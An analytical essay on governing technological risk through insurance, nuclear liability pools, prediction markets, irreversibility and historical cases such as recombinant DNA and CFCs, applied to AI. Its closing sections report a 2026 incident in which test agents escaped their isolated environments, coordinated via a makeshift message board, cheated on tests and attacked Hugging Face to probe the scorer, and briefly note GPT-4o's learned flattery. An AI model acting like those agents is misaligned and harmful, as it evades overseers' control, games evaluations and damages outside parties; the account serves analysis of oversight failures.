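A warehouse has a 1% yearly chance of a fire that would cost $10 million, so an insurer might charge $130,000 a year: $100,000 for the average loss and $30,000 for its own costs and profit. If sprinklers would cut the chance to 0.4%, the average loss falls by $60,000, and the insurer can reduce the premium by that amount. Insurance turns a rare loss into a yearly bill, so an owner who can install sprinklers for $30,000 a year will do so even if no warehouse he knows of has ever burned down.

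Insurers can price risk even when causes are complex, as long as losses are common. For example, they can set premiums for young drivers from a record of many such drivers, without knowing why they crash more often. Insurers also have to see what their clients do. If an insurer can't tell which buildings have sprinklers, every owner pays the same premium, and insured owners have less reason to be careful.

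Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance could discipline AI companies in this way. They point to owners of American commercial buildings, who responded to rising premiums in disaster-prone areas with improvements such as new roofs. Cyber insurers likewise reduce premiums for companies with good security and turn some others away. Tomei and colleagues do not think markets alone can protect society, and they note that insurers find AI systems hard to assess because nobody can see clearly how the systems work.

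Rare losses are much harder to price. Suppose an insurer covers a possible $1 billion loss and considers yearly risks of 1% and 0.2% equally likely. Its expected loss is $6 million a year. After twenty years without a loss, that estimate falls only to about $5.7 million. The insurer can barely distinguish a careful client from a lucky one by their records, so it can't use those records to reward care.

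Insurers may also be unable to cover losses that happen together, even if they know the risk exactly. If 10,000 companies each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million, and their losses are independent, about 100 will make a claim in a typical year and hardly ever more than 140, so an insurer with $140 million is fairly safe. Now suppose all 10,000 use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a fault in it will hit all of them at once. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. Tomei and colleagues warn that many industries now share the same models.

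One remedy is the catastrophe bond. Investors lend money at a high rate of interest and lose it if a stated disaster happens, which spreads the loss beyond the insurance industry. Many of these bonds use a simple trigger, such as a certain wind speed, so that they pay quickly, but the trigger may not match the actual damage. It is hard to think of a good trigger for an AI disaster, and the whole market for these bonds is worth tens of billions of dollars, well short of a trillion.

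A judgement-proof firm also has little reason to buy insurance. Shavell's example is a person with $10,000 who might owe $100,000. If he buys full cover, most of his premium covers the $90,000 that he could not have paid anyway. Governments therefore often make liability insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers. Compulsory insurance works only if an insurer will sell it. In 1976 the American government ordered a vaccine against swine flu, but the manufacturers could not get full liability insurance, as Epstein recounts in *Products Liability*. Congress then made the government liable for injuries instead of the manufacturers.

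### The nuclear precedent

In 1957 a US government study estimated that the worst nuclear reactor accident could do $7 billion of property damage, but private insurers together offered only $60 million of cover. Companies would not build reactors with so little cover, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. It promised up to $500 million of public money for each accident and limited the industry's liability to $560 million, the sum of the public money and the private cover.

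The Act has since replaced most of the public money with the industry's own. Each large plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. This makes about $16 billion available. If the damage exceeds that, the companies owe nothing more, and Congress has promised to decide what to do. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

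Sharing the bill for an accident gives each owner a reason to worry about the others' reactors. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants, and the institute's ratings affect what owners pay to insure their property. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, referring to the companies. The companies also feared that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power, so the shared bill was only one of their reasons for setting up the institute.

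The Act did not produce a price for a catastrophe, because the companies do not pay for the worst accidents. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $190 billion, more than ten times the American fund. Estimates of what the limit on liability saves the companies vary widely, and too few reactors have melted down to show which is right. A 1990 estimate was about $22 million a year for each reactor, which a later paper corrected to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office put the figure at about $600,000 in 2008.

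A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch each other, which could help because they understand each other's work better than officials do. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, and one fault might affect several of them at once. Regulators also license every reactor and keep inspectors at the plants, so the nuclear industry's safety record is weak evidence of what insurance would achieve alone.

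### Insuring AI in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, insurers began to sell cover for ordinary AI failures. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, offered policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when a company's AI tool performs worse than it did at the start. For example, a policy might pay if a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. An insurer can test the tool's performance before it sells the policy and again after a claim. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combined insurance with a safety standard and audits for AI agents.

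Meanwhile other insurers tried to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use their own exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could bear a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a fault that caused thousands of losses at once. The newspaper had also reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, which would pay for 0.03% of a $1 trillion disaster.

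If an insurer excludes a chatbot's mistakes from a business's policy, the business has to pay for them itself, which may make it more careful. An exclusion does much less to restrain a developer that might cause more harm than it could pay for. A refusal to insure also doesn't show that a technology is dangerous. The insurers that refused to cover the swine flu vaccine in 1976 were afraid of lawsuits and had no special knowledge of whether it was safe.

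### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

A prediction market pays people for predicting events correctly. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a flood wall fails this year. If it trades at 10 cents, traders as a group put the chance of failure at about 10%. An engineer who has seen cracks in the wall can make money by buying the contract, and her purchases raise the price even if nobody else knows about the cracks.

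Robin Hanson, the economist who wants fast systems to have more influence over slow ones, proposes that governments use such markets to choose policies. He calls the system futarchy, and his slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". In Clearer Thinking's *Systems of governance built on prediction markets (with Robin Hanson)* (2023), he introduces the idea with a company that is deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive:

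1. The company opens two markets in its shares.
2. Trades in the first count only if the chief executive leaves. Trades in the second count only if she stays. The company cancels all trades in the other market and returns the money.
3. Traders in the first market therefore estimate what the company would be worth without her, and traders in the second what it would be worth with her.
4. If the shares trade at $55 in the first market and $50 in the second, the board should let her go.

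A conditional market is a betting market in which bets on an outcome count only if a stated decision is taken. In a futarchy, voters and their representatives would choose a measure of how well the country was doing. Hanson suggests national income as a first attempt. Traders would then use conditional markets to bet on that measure with and without each proposed law, and a law would pass if they expected it to improve the measure.

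Prediction markets on the effects of laws would strengthen the weakest links in the feedback loop between voters and governments. A trader who studies a safety law can profit from what she learns, while a voter who does the same gains almost nothing. People who know different parts of a complex cause can each move the price without any of them understanding the whole. But a market can't reveal what nobody knows, so if nobody has separated the effect of AI on young workers' jobs from that of remote work, traders can only guess at it.

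### A useful law that looks harmful

Conditional markets have a serious problem with attribution. Suppose there is a 30% chance of serious AI incidents this year. The year's total harm will be 50 if they happen and 10 if they don't. A proposed law would cut harm by a fifth in either case. There is an 80% chance that legislators will pass it if there are incidents, and a 10% chance if there are not.

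| | Probability | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, law passes | 0.24 | 40 |
| Incidents, no law | 0.06 | 50 |
| No incidents, law passes | 0.07 | 8 |
| No incidents, no law | 0.63 | 10 |

Expected harm would be 17.6 if the law always passed and 22 if it never did. The overall probability that it passes is 0.31, and in 77% of those cases there have been incidents, so expected harm given that it passes is 32.8. If it does not pass, there have probably been no incidents, and expected harm is 13.5. Honest and well-informed traders will set prices close to 32.8 and 13.5. A government that read these prices as the effects of the law would wrongly conclude that the law more than doubled the harm.

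The same confounding makes hospitals look dangerous, because sick people go to them. The traders have made no mistake, because they are betting on how bad the year will be if the law passes, whereas the government wanted to know what difference the law would make. The final payments won't reveal the misunderstanding either, since the government takes only one of the two decisions and nobody sees the result of the other.

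One fix is to ignore early prices and let people trade until the decision is made. By then everyone knows whether there have been incidents. If there have, the prices are 40 with the law and 50 without it. If there haven't, they are 8 and 10. In both cases, the prices reflect the law's real effect. Hanson told Clearer Thinking that this solves the problem if everyone knows when the decision will come and the prices reflect whatever the decision-makers know. He would therefore let insiders trade. For a government, that could mean letting ministers bet on their own laws. The bias returns if ministers act on a report that no trader has seen.

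The other repair is to make some decisions at random. The government could announce that it will decide one case in ten by coin toss and that bets will count only in those cases. Because incidents do not influence a coin, the prices would be 17.6 and 22. In *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), Yiling Chen and colleagues showed that giving each option even a small chance of being chosen is enough to give traders the right incentives, provided that bets on unlikely options pay correspondingly more. But the government has to follow the coin's result. Legislators might accept that for parking rules, but they are unlikely to let a coin toss reject a safety law after a serious incident.

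The blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025) that the problem is more fundamental, because the prices themselves decide which bets count. Suppose traders bet on the safety score, out of 100, that each of two rules for delivery robots would get, and the city will adopt the rule with the higher price. Rule A will certainly score 60. Rule B is equally likely to score 90 or 10, so its average is 50 and A is the better choice. Just before the decision, an engineer may publish a test that reveals which score B would get. If the test shows 90, the city will choose B. If it shows 10, or if there is no test, the city will choose A and cancel the bets on B. Bets on B therefore count only if B scores 90, so traders should be willing to pay 90 for them until the last moment.

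In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson replied that the bias exists but is small and fixable by methods like those above. He is right about the example as long as everybody knows when trading ends, because without a test the price of B should fall to 50 just before the decision. But in real markets, traders can seldom be sure that nobody else knows something they don't. Each may keep thinking that B will win only if somebody has good news about it, so its price may stay too high. The size of this error is unclear because few organisations have let conditional markets make important decisions. Hanson recommends starting small, for example with markets on whether a change would help a project meet its deadline.

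### Betting on distant disasters

Prediction markets are less accurate about the distant future because bets on it tie up money for years. Suppose a contract will pay $100 in 30 years if some event happens, the true chance is 50% and the price is $40. A trader who knows the true chance can expect to gain 25%, which is only 0.75% a year. She would do better with a government bond, so the price may stay wrong. Hanson replies that she can sell once other people agree with her, which may happen long before the 30 years are up. An organisation that wants more accurate prices can also subsidise the market so that informed traders earn more. Neither approach helps much if no new evidence will appear for decades.

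Winners could not collect on bets about the worst disasters. A contract that pays $100 if humanity dies out is worthless, however likely extinction is. People can get around this by paying the person who bets on extinction in advance. In 2017 Bryan Caplan, the critic of voters' rationality, gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects AI to destroy humanity. If people still exist on 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. But doubling money over 13 years is a return of 5.5% a year, less than American shares have earned on average over the past century, so we can infer little from the terms about how likely either man thinks extinction is.

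Disasters that leave most people alive are easier to bet on, but the prices would be too small to guide policy. Suppose a law would halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 0.2% to 0.1%. A contract that pays $100 after a catastrophe should be worth 20 cents without the law and 10 cents with it, and trading fees alone could hide that difference. A government could instead ask traders to predict something more common, such as the number of serious AI incidents next year. It would have to hope, as Weil does with his punitive damages, that whatever prevents the smaller incidents also prevents the catastrophe.

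## Technologies whose harm cannot be undone

Most of the institutions described so far correct mistakes after they happen, and the first premise of the argument for markets depends on this being possible. But this approach fails if the first serious mistake is permanent.

Nielsen describes two calculations about thermonuclear weapons. In 1946 physicists examined whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and concluded that it would not. In 1954 the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a blast equal to 6 million tonnes of TNT and got 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not react. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Weapons designers could learn from this error, but nobody would have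 survived to learn from one in the 1946 calculation.

### Too early to know, too late to change

Mistakes can also last because people have come to depend on the technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

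A city with a hundred cars could easily ban them, but nobody there has heard of smog. By the time it has a million cars and everybody can see the smog, a ban is much harder because people have bought homes an hour's drive from work. Of the five links, observation and attribution fail early on, and the ability to change course fails later.

The dilemma is less severe when a new technology does harm in a familiar way. Chemists can predict much of what a new engine will emit before anyone sells the engine. Parson, a law professor, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the slowest and most bitter disputes have mostly concerned newly discovered ways of doing harm, even when the technology was old. He adds that regulators who start late and catch up succeed only if the environment can tolerate the delay.

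Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be found quickly and fixed cheaply. Suppose a region expects to need much more electricity. It could build one big power station for $2 billion, or ten small ones with the same total output for $250 million each ($2.5 billion in all). If it builds the small ones one at a time and finds after the second that it needs no more, it has spent only $500 million. If the only other possibility is that it needs all ten, the small stations cost less on average whenever the chance of stopping after two is above 25%.

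Collingridge also saw how mistakes in a large system can stay hidden. Energy planners build extra capacity in case demand grows, and consumers use more because energy is plentiful. The forecast then seems to have been right, even though the extra capacity helped create the demand. He didn't expect competition to solve the problem, because rivals may all refine the same design instead of looking for another.

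His advice has gaps. Genus and Stirling point out that he wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or give them real influence. Reversing a decision also may not reverse its effects. A factory can stop making a chemical within a day, but the chemical may stay in the air for a century.

### Limiting the damage while learning

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how American regulators handled five dangers, including toxic chemicals and nuclear power. They explain that trial and error works badly for such problems, partly because a trial may involve the whole planet. Polluted groundwater can take centuries to recover, and persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. With more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use, regulators could not watch them all.

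They had expected to find that regulators had botched the job. Instead they found the beginnings of a sensible system:

- Try to prevent accidents, but also limit the damage from those that happen anyway.
- Where the danger is uncertain, assume the worst.
- Test for harm instead of waiting for experience to reveal it.
- Set priorities, because nobody can study every risk at once.

*Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks*, a Christian Science Monitor review of the book, adds learning from experience to the list of strategies. The other strategies make this learning possible by keeping early mistakes small.

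In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators made errors, equipment failed and part of the reactor core melted, but a thick containment building held in most of the radioactive material. According to Morone and Woodhouse, the accident exposed people living within fifty miles to, on average, less than 1% of the radiation they get from natural sources in a year. The industry could then study a meltdown that had hurt almost nobody.

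Morone and Woodhouse ask whether the United States avoided catastrophe through skill or luck. The overall record can't settle this, because a few decades without one are weak evidence about a rare danger. Three Mile Island is better evidence, because one safeguard worked after several others had failed.

### What waiting is worth

If a mistake would be permanent, it may be better to wait. Suppose a technology could be used for two periods. There is a 90% chance that it is safe and yields a benefit of 10 in each period. Otherwise, it yields nothing and causes a one-time loss of 150 when people adopt it.

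Adopting it now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150, or +3 on average. Suppose research will reveal by the end of the first period whether the technology is safe. If society waits for the result and adopts the technology only if it is safe, the average value is 0.9 × 10, or +9. Waiting gives up an average benefit of 9 in the first period but avoids an average loss of 15.

The result is very different if people can learn the facts only by using the technology. If they wait one period, they learn nothing and have only one period of benefit left. Adopting then is worth 9 − 15, or −6, so they should reject it and get nothing. Adopting now is worth +3, so it is better than waiting.

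Much of the dispute between precaution and trial therefore depends on where the information comes from. If research might not reveal the answer in time, waiting is worth 9 times the chance that it will, so waiting is better if that chance is above one in three. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general principle that being able to decide later, with more knowledge, has a value of its own, which an irreversible choice destroys. Their examples included whether to develop a piece of wilderness.

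A small trial can be a good compromise. If a trial at a tenth of full scale reveals whether the technology is safe and does only a tenth of the harm, then running the trial and moving to full use only if it goes well is worth +8.4. But if the trial itself could cause the entire loss of 150, as releasing a self-spreading organism might, the same plan is worth −5.1.

### A model of gradual adoption

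*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) analyses the same choice for a technology that could spread through the whole economy, with generative AI as the main example. Each sector, such as farming or banking, can use an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If a disaster reveals it, some sectors that have adopted the technology will be unable to switch back, and the harm there will continue permanently. Society is unsure at first whether the danger exists, but becomes more optimistic with each year without a disaster.

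In the simplest version, where the two technologies suit every sector equally well, a sector should adopt the new one when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

- Q_N and Q_O are the productivity of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates.
- μ is the current probability that the danger exists, and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive.
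- η is the chance that the sector could not switch back.
- δ is the harm after a disaster, as a multiple of what the sector produces with the new technology.
- ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

The left side is the sector's immediate gain from the new technology, and the right side is the chance of a disaster that traps the sector, multiplied by everything it would then lose.

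In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the danger exists. If it does, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology at that point would be unable to switch back, and the harm would range from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that the danger exists falls from 20% to about 8%. If the new technology's productivity grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's, under the formula the safest sectors adopt it after about 18 years and all sectors have done so after about 40.

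Surprisingly, faster improvement in the new technology can be a reason to adopt it later. With an advantage of 1.8 points a year, the safest sectors adopt after about 9 years, but the most dangerous ones wait almost 60. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the possible loss grows along with the benefit. A few years' delay also matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future. If a disaster would do less harm than the technology does good, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

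Danger explains only part of the early delay in the example. Sectors also wait because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so at first they gain nothing by switching. If it started out 20% better, the safest sectors would adopt it after about 3 years under the same formula, though the most dangerous would still wait about 36.

The model also assumes that society learns equally fast however many sectors use the technology. This assumption made waiting attractive in the two-period example. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it on the grounds that people can often recognise a potential misuse before a technology is widespread. But they accept that early use might teach people about the dangers, in which case it could be worth trying the technology in a few sectors first.

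Firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt in the wrong order, with more dangerous sectors going first. For example, a social media company might be among the first to adopt AI because it profits from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this. A simpler rule would let the safer sectors choose freely and keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until the risk looked low enough. Either policy requires a regulator who knows roughly which sectors are dangerous, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the numbers for AI.

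### What delay costs

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that this kind of caution often made people less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he criticised the rule that nobody should try anything without proof that it will do no harm. He argued that the rule prevents the trials that would show which things are safe, and that people die of dangers that the new technology would have removed. According to Econlib, American regulators have often set safety standards that aim for a one-in-a-million risk, which is roughly each person's chance of dying in any given hour.

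Wildavsky also contrasted anticipation, predicting and preventing particular dangers, with resilience, the ability to recover from whatever happens. A town can spend money on a wall against the flood it expects or on a hospital that would help in a flood, a fire or an epidemic. If it can't predict which will come, the hospital may save more lives. Wealth also helps with many kinds of danger, so he saw delaying economic growth as dangerous in itself.

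The two-period example can account for both objections. If the technology yields more than about 16.7 a period instead of 10, adopting now is better than waiting, even if waiting would reveal the truth. Adopting now is also better if resilience cuts the possible loss from 150 to less than 90. So Wildavsky is right that delay needs a justification, and his preference for trial is sound for most products, whose mistakes are small and quick to appear. He is also right that deaths from delay are permanent too. But resilience requires survivors with enough left to rebuild, so it offers little protection against the worst disasters.

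Waiting can also give people time to build defences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Nielsen (2024) examines this idea in detail in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. In the example, waiting is better than adopting now even if nobody learns anything, as long as new defences cut the loss from 150 to less than 60. Nielsen warns that people often disagree about what counts as a defence. A missile shield protects a country but may also tempt it to strike first.

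Precaution need not mean a ban. In an article about gene drives, Gregory Kaebnick and his co-authors argue that precaution can be consistent with support for science. The Hastings Center's *"Off Ramps Rather than Barricades" in Governance of Emerging Technologies* summarises their argument.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. Techniques for combining DNA from different species, known as recombinant DNA, soon became much easier to use. Nobody had fallen ill, but in July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

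The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of America's biological research, issued guidelines that bound the institutions it funded. The guidelines required sealed laboratories for some experiments and, for others, weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, so that any that escaped would probably die out.

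This arrangement let scientists learn about the technology's risks before it was in general use. Government researchers in a high-security laboratory put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages, and in 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by altered bacteria.

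Experts warned of the risks, but non-experts had some say in the response. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard for several months while a board of residents studied them. The board recommended allowing the experiments with a few extra precautions.

Several things made the problem manageable. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public money that the NIH could withhold. The researchers knew each other and would have been the first to be infected by anything that escaped. Hardly anyone was yet making money from the technology, so there was no industry to resist a pause.

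It is harder to say whether the precautions prevented any harm. Morone and Woodhouse report that thousands of experiments had caused no known health problems, but we would expect the same if the danger had never existed. Parson allows that scientists may have known so little that their risk assessment was mostly a ritual, and that humanity may have been lucky. The mouse experiments are some evidence against this, but only for the danger they tested, and they were done after most of the research had resumed.

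### The ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind leaded petrol, also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1920s. These gases replaced poisonous or flammable ones in refrigerators, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. They were popular because they hardly reacted with anything.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that such stable gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would split them and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because the reaction does not use it up.

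Before anyone had measured any ozone loss caused by CFCs, many American shoppers stopped buying spray cans, one large manufacturer dropped CFCs in 1975, and the government banned most uses in spray cans in 1978. The market's response was impressive, since a shopper who gave up hairspray got almost none of the benefit. But switching was easy because other propellants were cheap. CFC use in refrigeration, foam and electronics cleaning kept growing.

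The scientific case then seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 the estimate had fallen to 2% to 4%. DuPont, the largest producer, scaled back its search for substitutes when new rules began to look unlikely.

In May 1985, three British scientists reported that spring ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. Models had not predicted the loss because they left out reactions on the icy clouds that form over Antarctica. In September 1987, before scientists had agreed on the cause, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Evidence from aircraft soon confirmed that chlorine was the cause. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and by 1992 governments had agreed to end production in rich countries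 by 1996.

The treaty was easy to correct in Collingridge's sense, because expert panels reviewed the evidence every few years and governments could tighten the limits without negotiating a new agreement. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest could hope to profit from substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

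The ozone layer could also survive some cheating. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom suggests that imperfect regulation may be enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, whereas a single breach of the rules on self-replicating machines could be fatal. Later events support him on ozone. In 2018 scientists discovered that someone was still releasing a banned CFC, and other scientists traced much of the pollution to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery, and the ozone layer continued to recover.

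Recovery is slow, however. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level around 2066. The world was also lucky that industry had used chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that products based on bromine could have caused a catastrophic ozone hole worldwide in the 1970s, before anyone was prepared for it.

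### Who gave the warning

| | Recombinant DNA | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Time from public warning to main rules | 2 years | 13 years |
| Industry that depended on it | Almost none | Large and established |
| Measured harm when the rules came | None | Severe ozone loss, cause still disputed |
| Where better evidence came from | Contained experiments | Laboratory work, models and measurements of the atmosphere |
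| Who could enforce limits | Mainly one research funder | Many governments together |

The difference in speed fits Collingridge's dilemma, since scientists recognized the risks of recombinant DNA early and those of CFCs late. It also fits Parson's view that newly discovered kinds of harm are the hardest to control when an industry already depends on the product.

Both warnings came from scientists whose jobs did not depend on selling the product, rather than from elections or prices. Refrigerators worked well and their owners were satisfied, so manufacturers couldn't learn about damage in the stratosphere from their sales. Voters couldn't have noticed it either. Once warned, voters and shoppers helped by pressuring governments and companies. Firms then developed substitutes, the task they were best at, though DuPont did so in earnest only when it expected regulation.

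An expert warning isn't enough on its own, as the early warnings about leaded petrol showed. Industry funded most of the research on lead, whereas much of the work on CFCs was publicly funded, and independent scientists could check the companies' claims. By 1985 they could also point to a hole in the ozone layer, which was much easier to see than the harm lead did to any one child.

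## Applying the comparison to artificial intelligence

Scientists outside the chemical industry could measure the ozone layer for themselves. Much of the evidence about the most advanced AI is on the computers of the companies that develop it, so the public often depends on those companies to notice problems and report them. How much this matters depends on the kind of harm:

- Quick harms fall on the customer within days or weeks. A retailer's AI agent promises refunds that the retailer doesn't offer, and the retailer has to pay them.
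- Slow and diffuse harms build up over years across many people. If pupils let AI write their essays, a whole generation may learn to write a little worse.
- Rare catastrophes may happen before anyone has suffered a smaller loss. AI might help terrorists make a biological weapon, or AI agents might shut down hospitals across a country.

| Who needs the signal | Quick harms | Slow and diffuse harms | Rare catastrophes |
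|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Losses they notice at once | Little, and they may even gain | Nothing beforehand |
| Voters | Little, but buyers can act without them | Worry without a clear cause | Expert warnings and near misses |
| Insurers | Frequent claims, which they can price | Few claims, because causes are hard to prove | No record from which to set a price |
| Agencies | Complaints | Statistics that arrive years late | Test results and incident reports, if developers share them |

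Markets deal best with quick harms. Tomei and colleagues describe how a company might judge an AI product:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − λ × standard deviation of the return

Here λ measures how much the company dislikes uncertainty. Suppose λ is 0.5 for the retailer. One agent is expected to earn it $10 million, with a standard deviation of $6 million because the agent sometimes makes expensive mistakes. A more reliable rival is expected to earn $9 million, with a standard deviation of $2 million. The risk-adjusted values are $7 million and $8 million, so the retailer buys the reliable agent and rewards its developer for the extra care. But, as Tomei and colleagues note, the expected return normally leaves out costs to other people. The retailer's figures would stay the same even if one of the agents had a small chance of helping criminals break into a hospital.

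Developers respond to embarrassing failures. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users soon taught it to repeat racial slurs. Nielsen thinks this failure encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop ways of preventing such behaviour. Quick feedback can still mislead developers, as it did when users rewarded GPT-4o for flattering them.

Buyers may benefit, at least for a while, from uses of AI that cause harm slowly. A pupil who uses it gets a better mark, and an employer who hires fewer beginners saves on wages. By the time a change appears in national statistics, researchers may disagree about its cause, as they do about changes in young workers' employment. Nielsen expects many of the harms from very advanced AI to stay hidden for a long time and to result from the progress of the whole field, so people won't be able to blame any one company.

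For catastrophes, people have to rely largely on near misses, and in 2026 they had several.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software, so it had tested them without some of the safeguards used in its public products. It ran the agents in test environments meant to be isolated. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to reach the internet and used a system for storing software as a message board.

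OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the two organisations found about 1,200 agents on the message board, some 700 of which joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to get the test's answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it rejected answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

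The accounts by OpenAI and Forlini give this order of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity causes an outage. OpenAI rebuilds the system, which wipes the message board, and restarts the tests. The agents set up a new board. |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak. |
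| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the attack affected its own data. |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Someone at OpenAI had observed part of the problem almost eight weeks before the company understood it. The people who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, so they repaired the damage without removing its cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

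Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack before the two companies' security teams spoke. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, Hugging Face had already done so. This is encouraging, but Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff and AI agents, and a small hospital might not have noticed such an attack.

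The agents themselves had received plenty of feedback. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test systems had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that the rewards in training had reinforced them. It thinks this may have contributed to the attack. GPT-4o had also learned behavior its developers didn't want from the rewards used in its training.

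### Why OpenAI changed course

OpenAI made several costly decisions in the following months. In August it paused part of its training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September another model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). At the end of that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

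Complaints from customers probably did not cause these decisions. OpenAI says that the July attack did not affect its customers' data or its products, so customers had no direct damage to complain about. It is also unlikely that customers left in large numbers, because press reports put OpenAI's revenue at more than $40 billion a year in mid-August and nearly $70 billion in late September. The higher figure comes from unnamed sources, and the two may not measure the same thing. OpenAI also released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, so revenue could have risen even if the attack had driven some customers away. OpenAI may still have feared losing customers after a worse incident, which revenue figures would not show.

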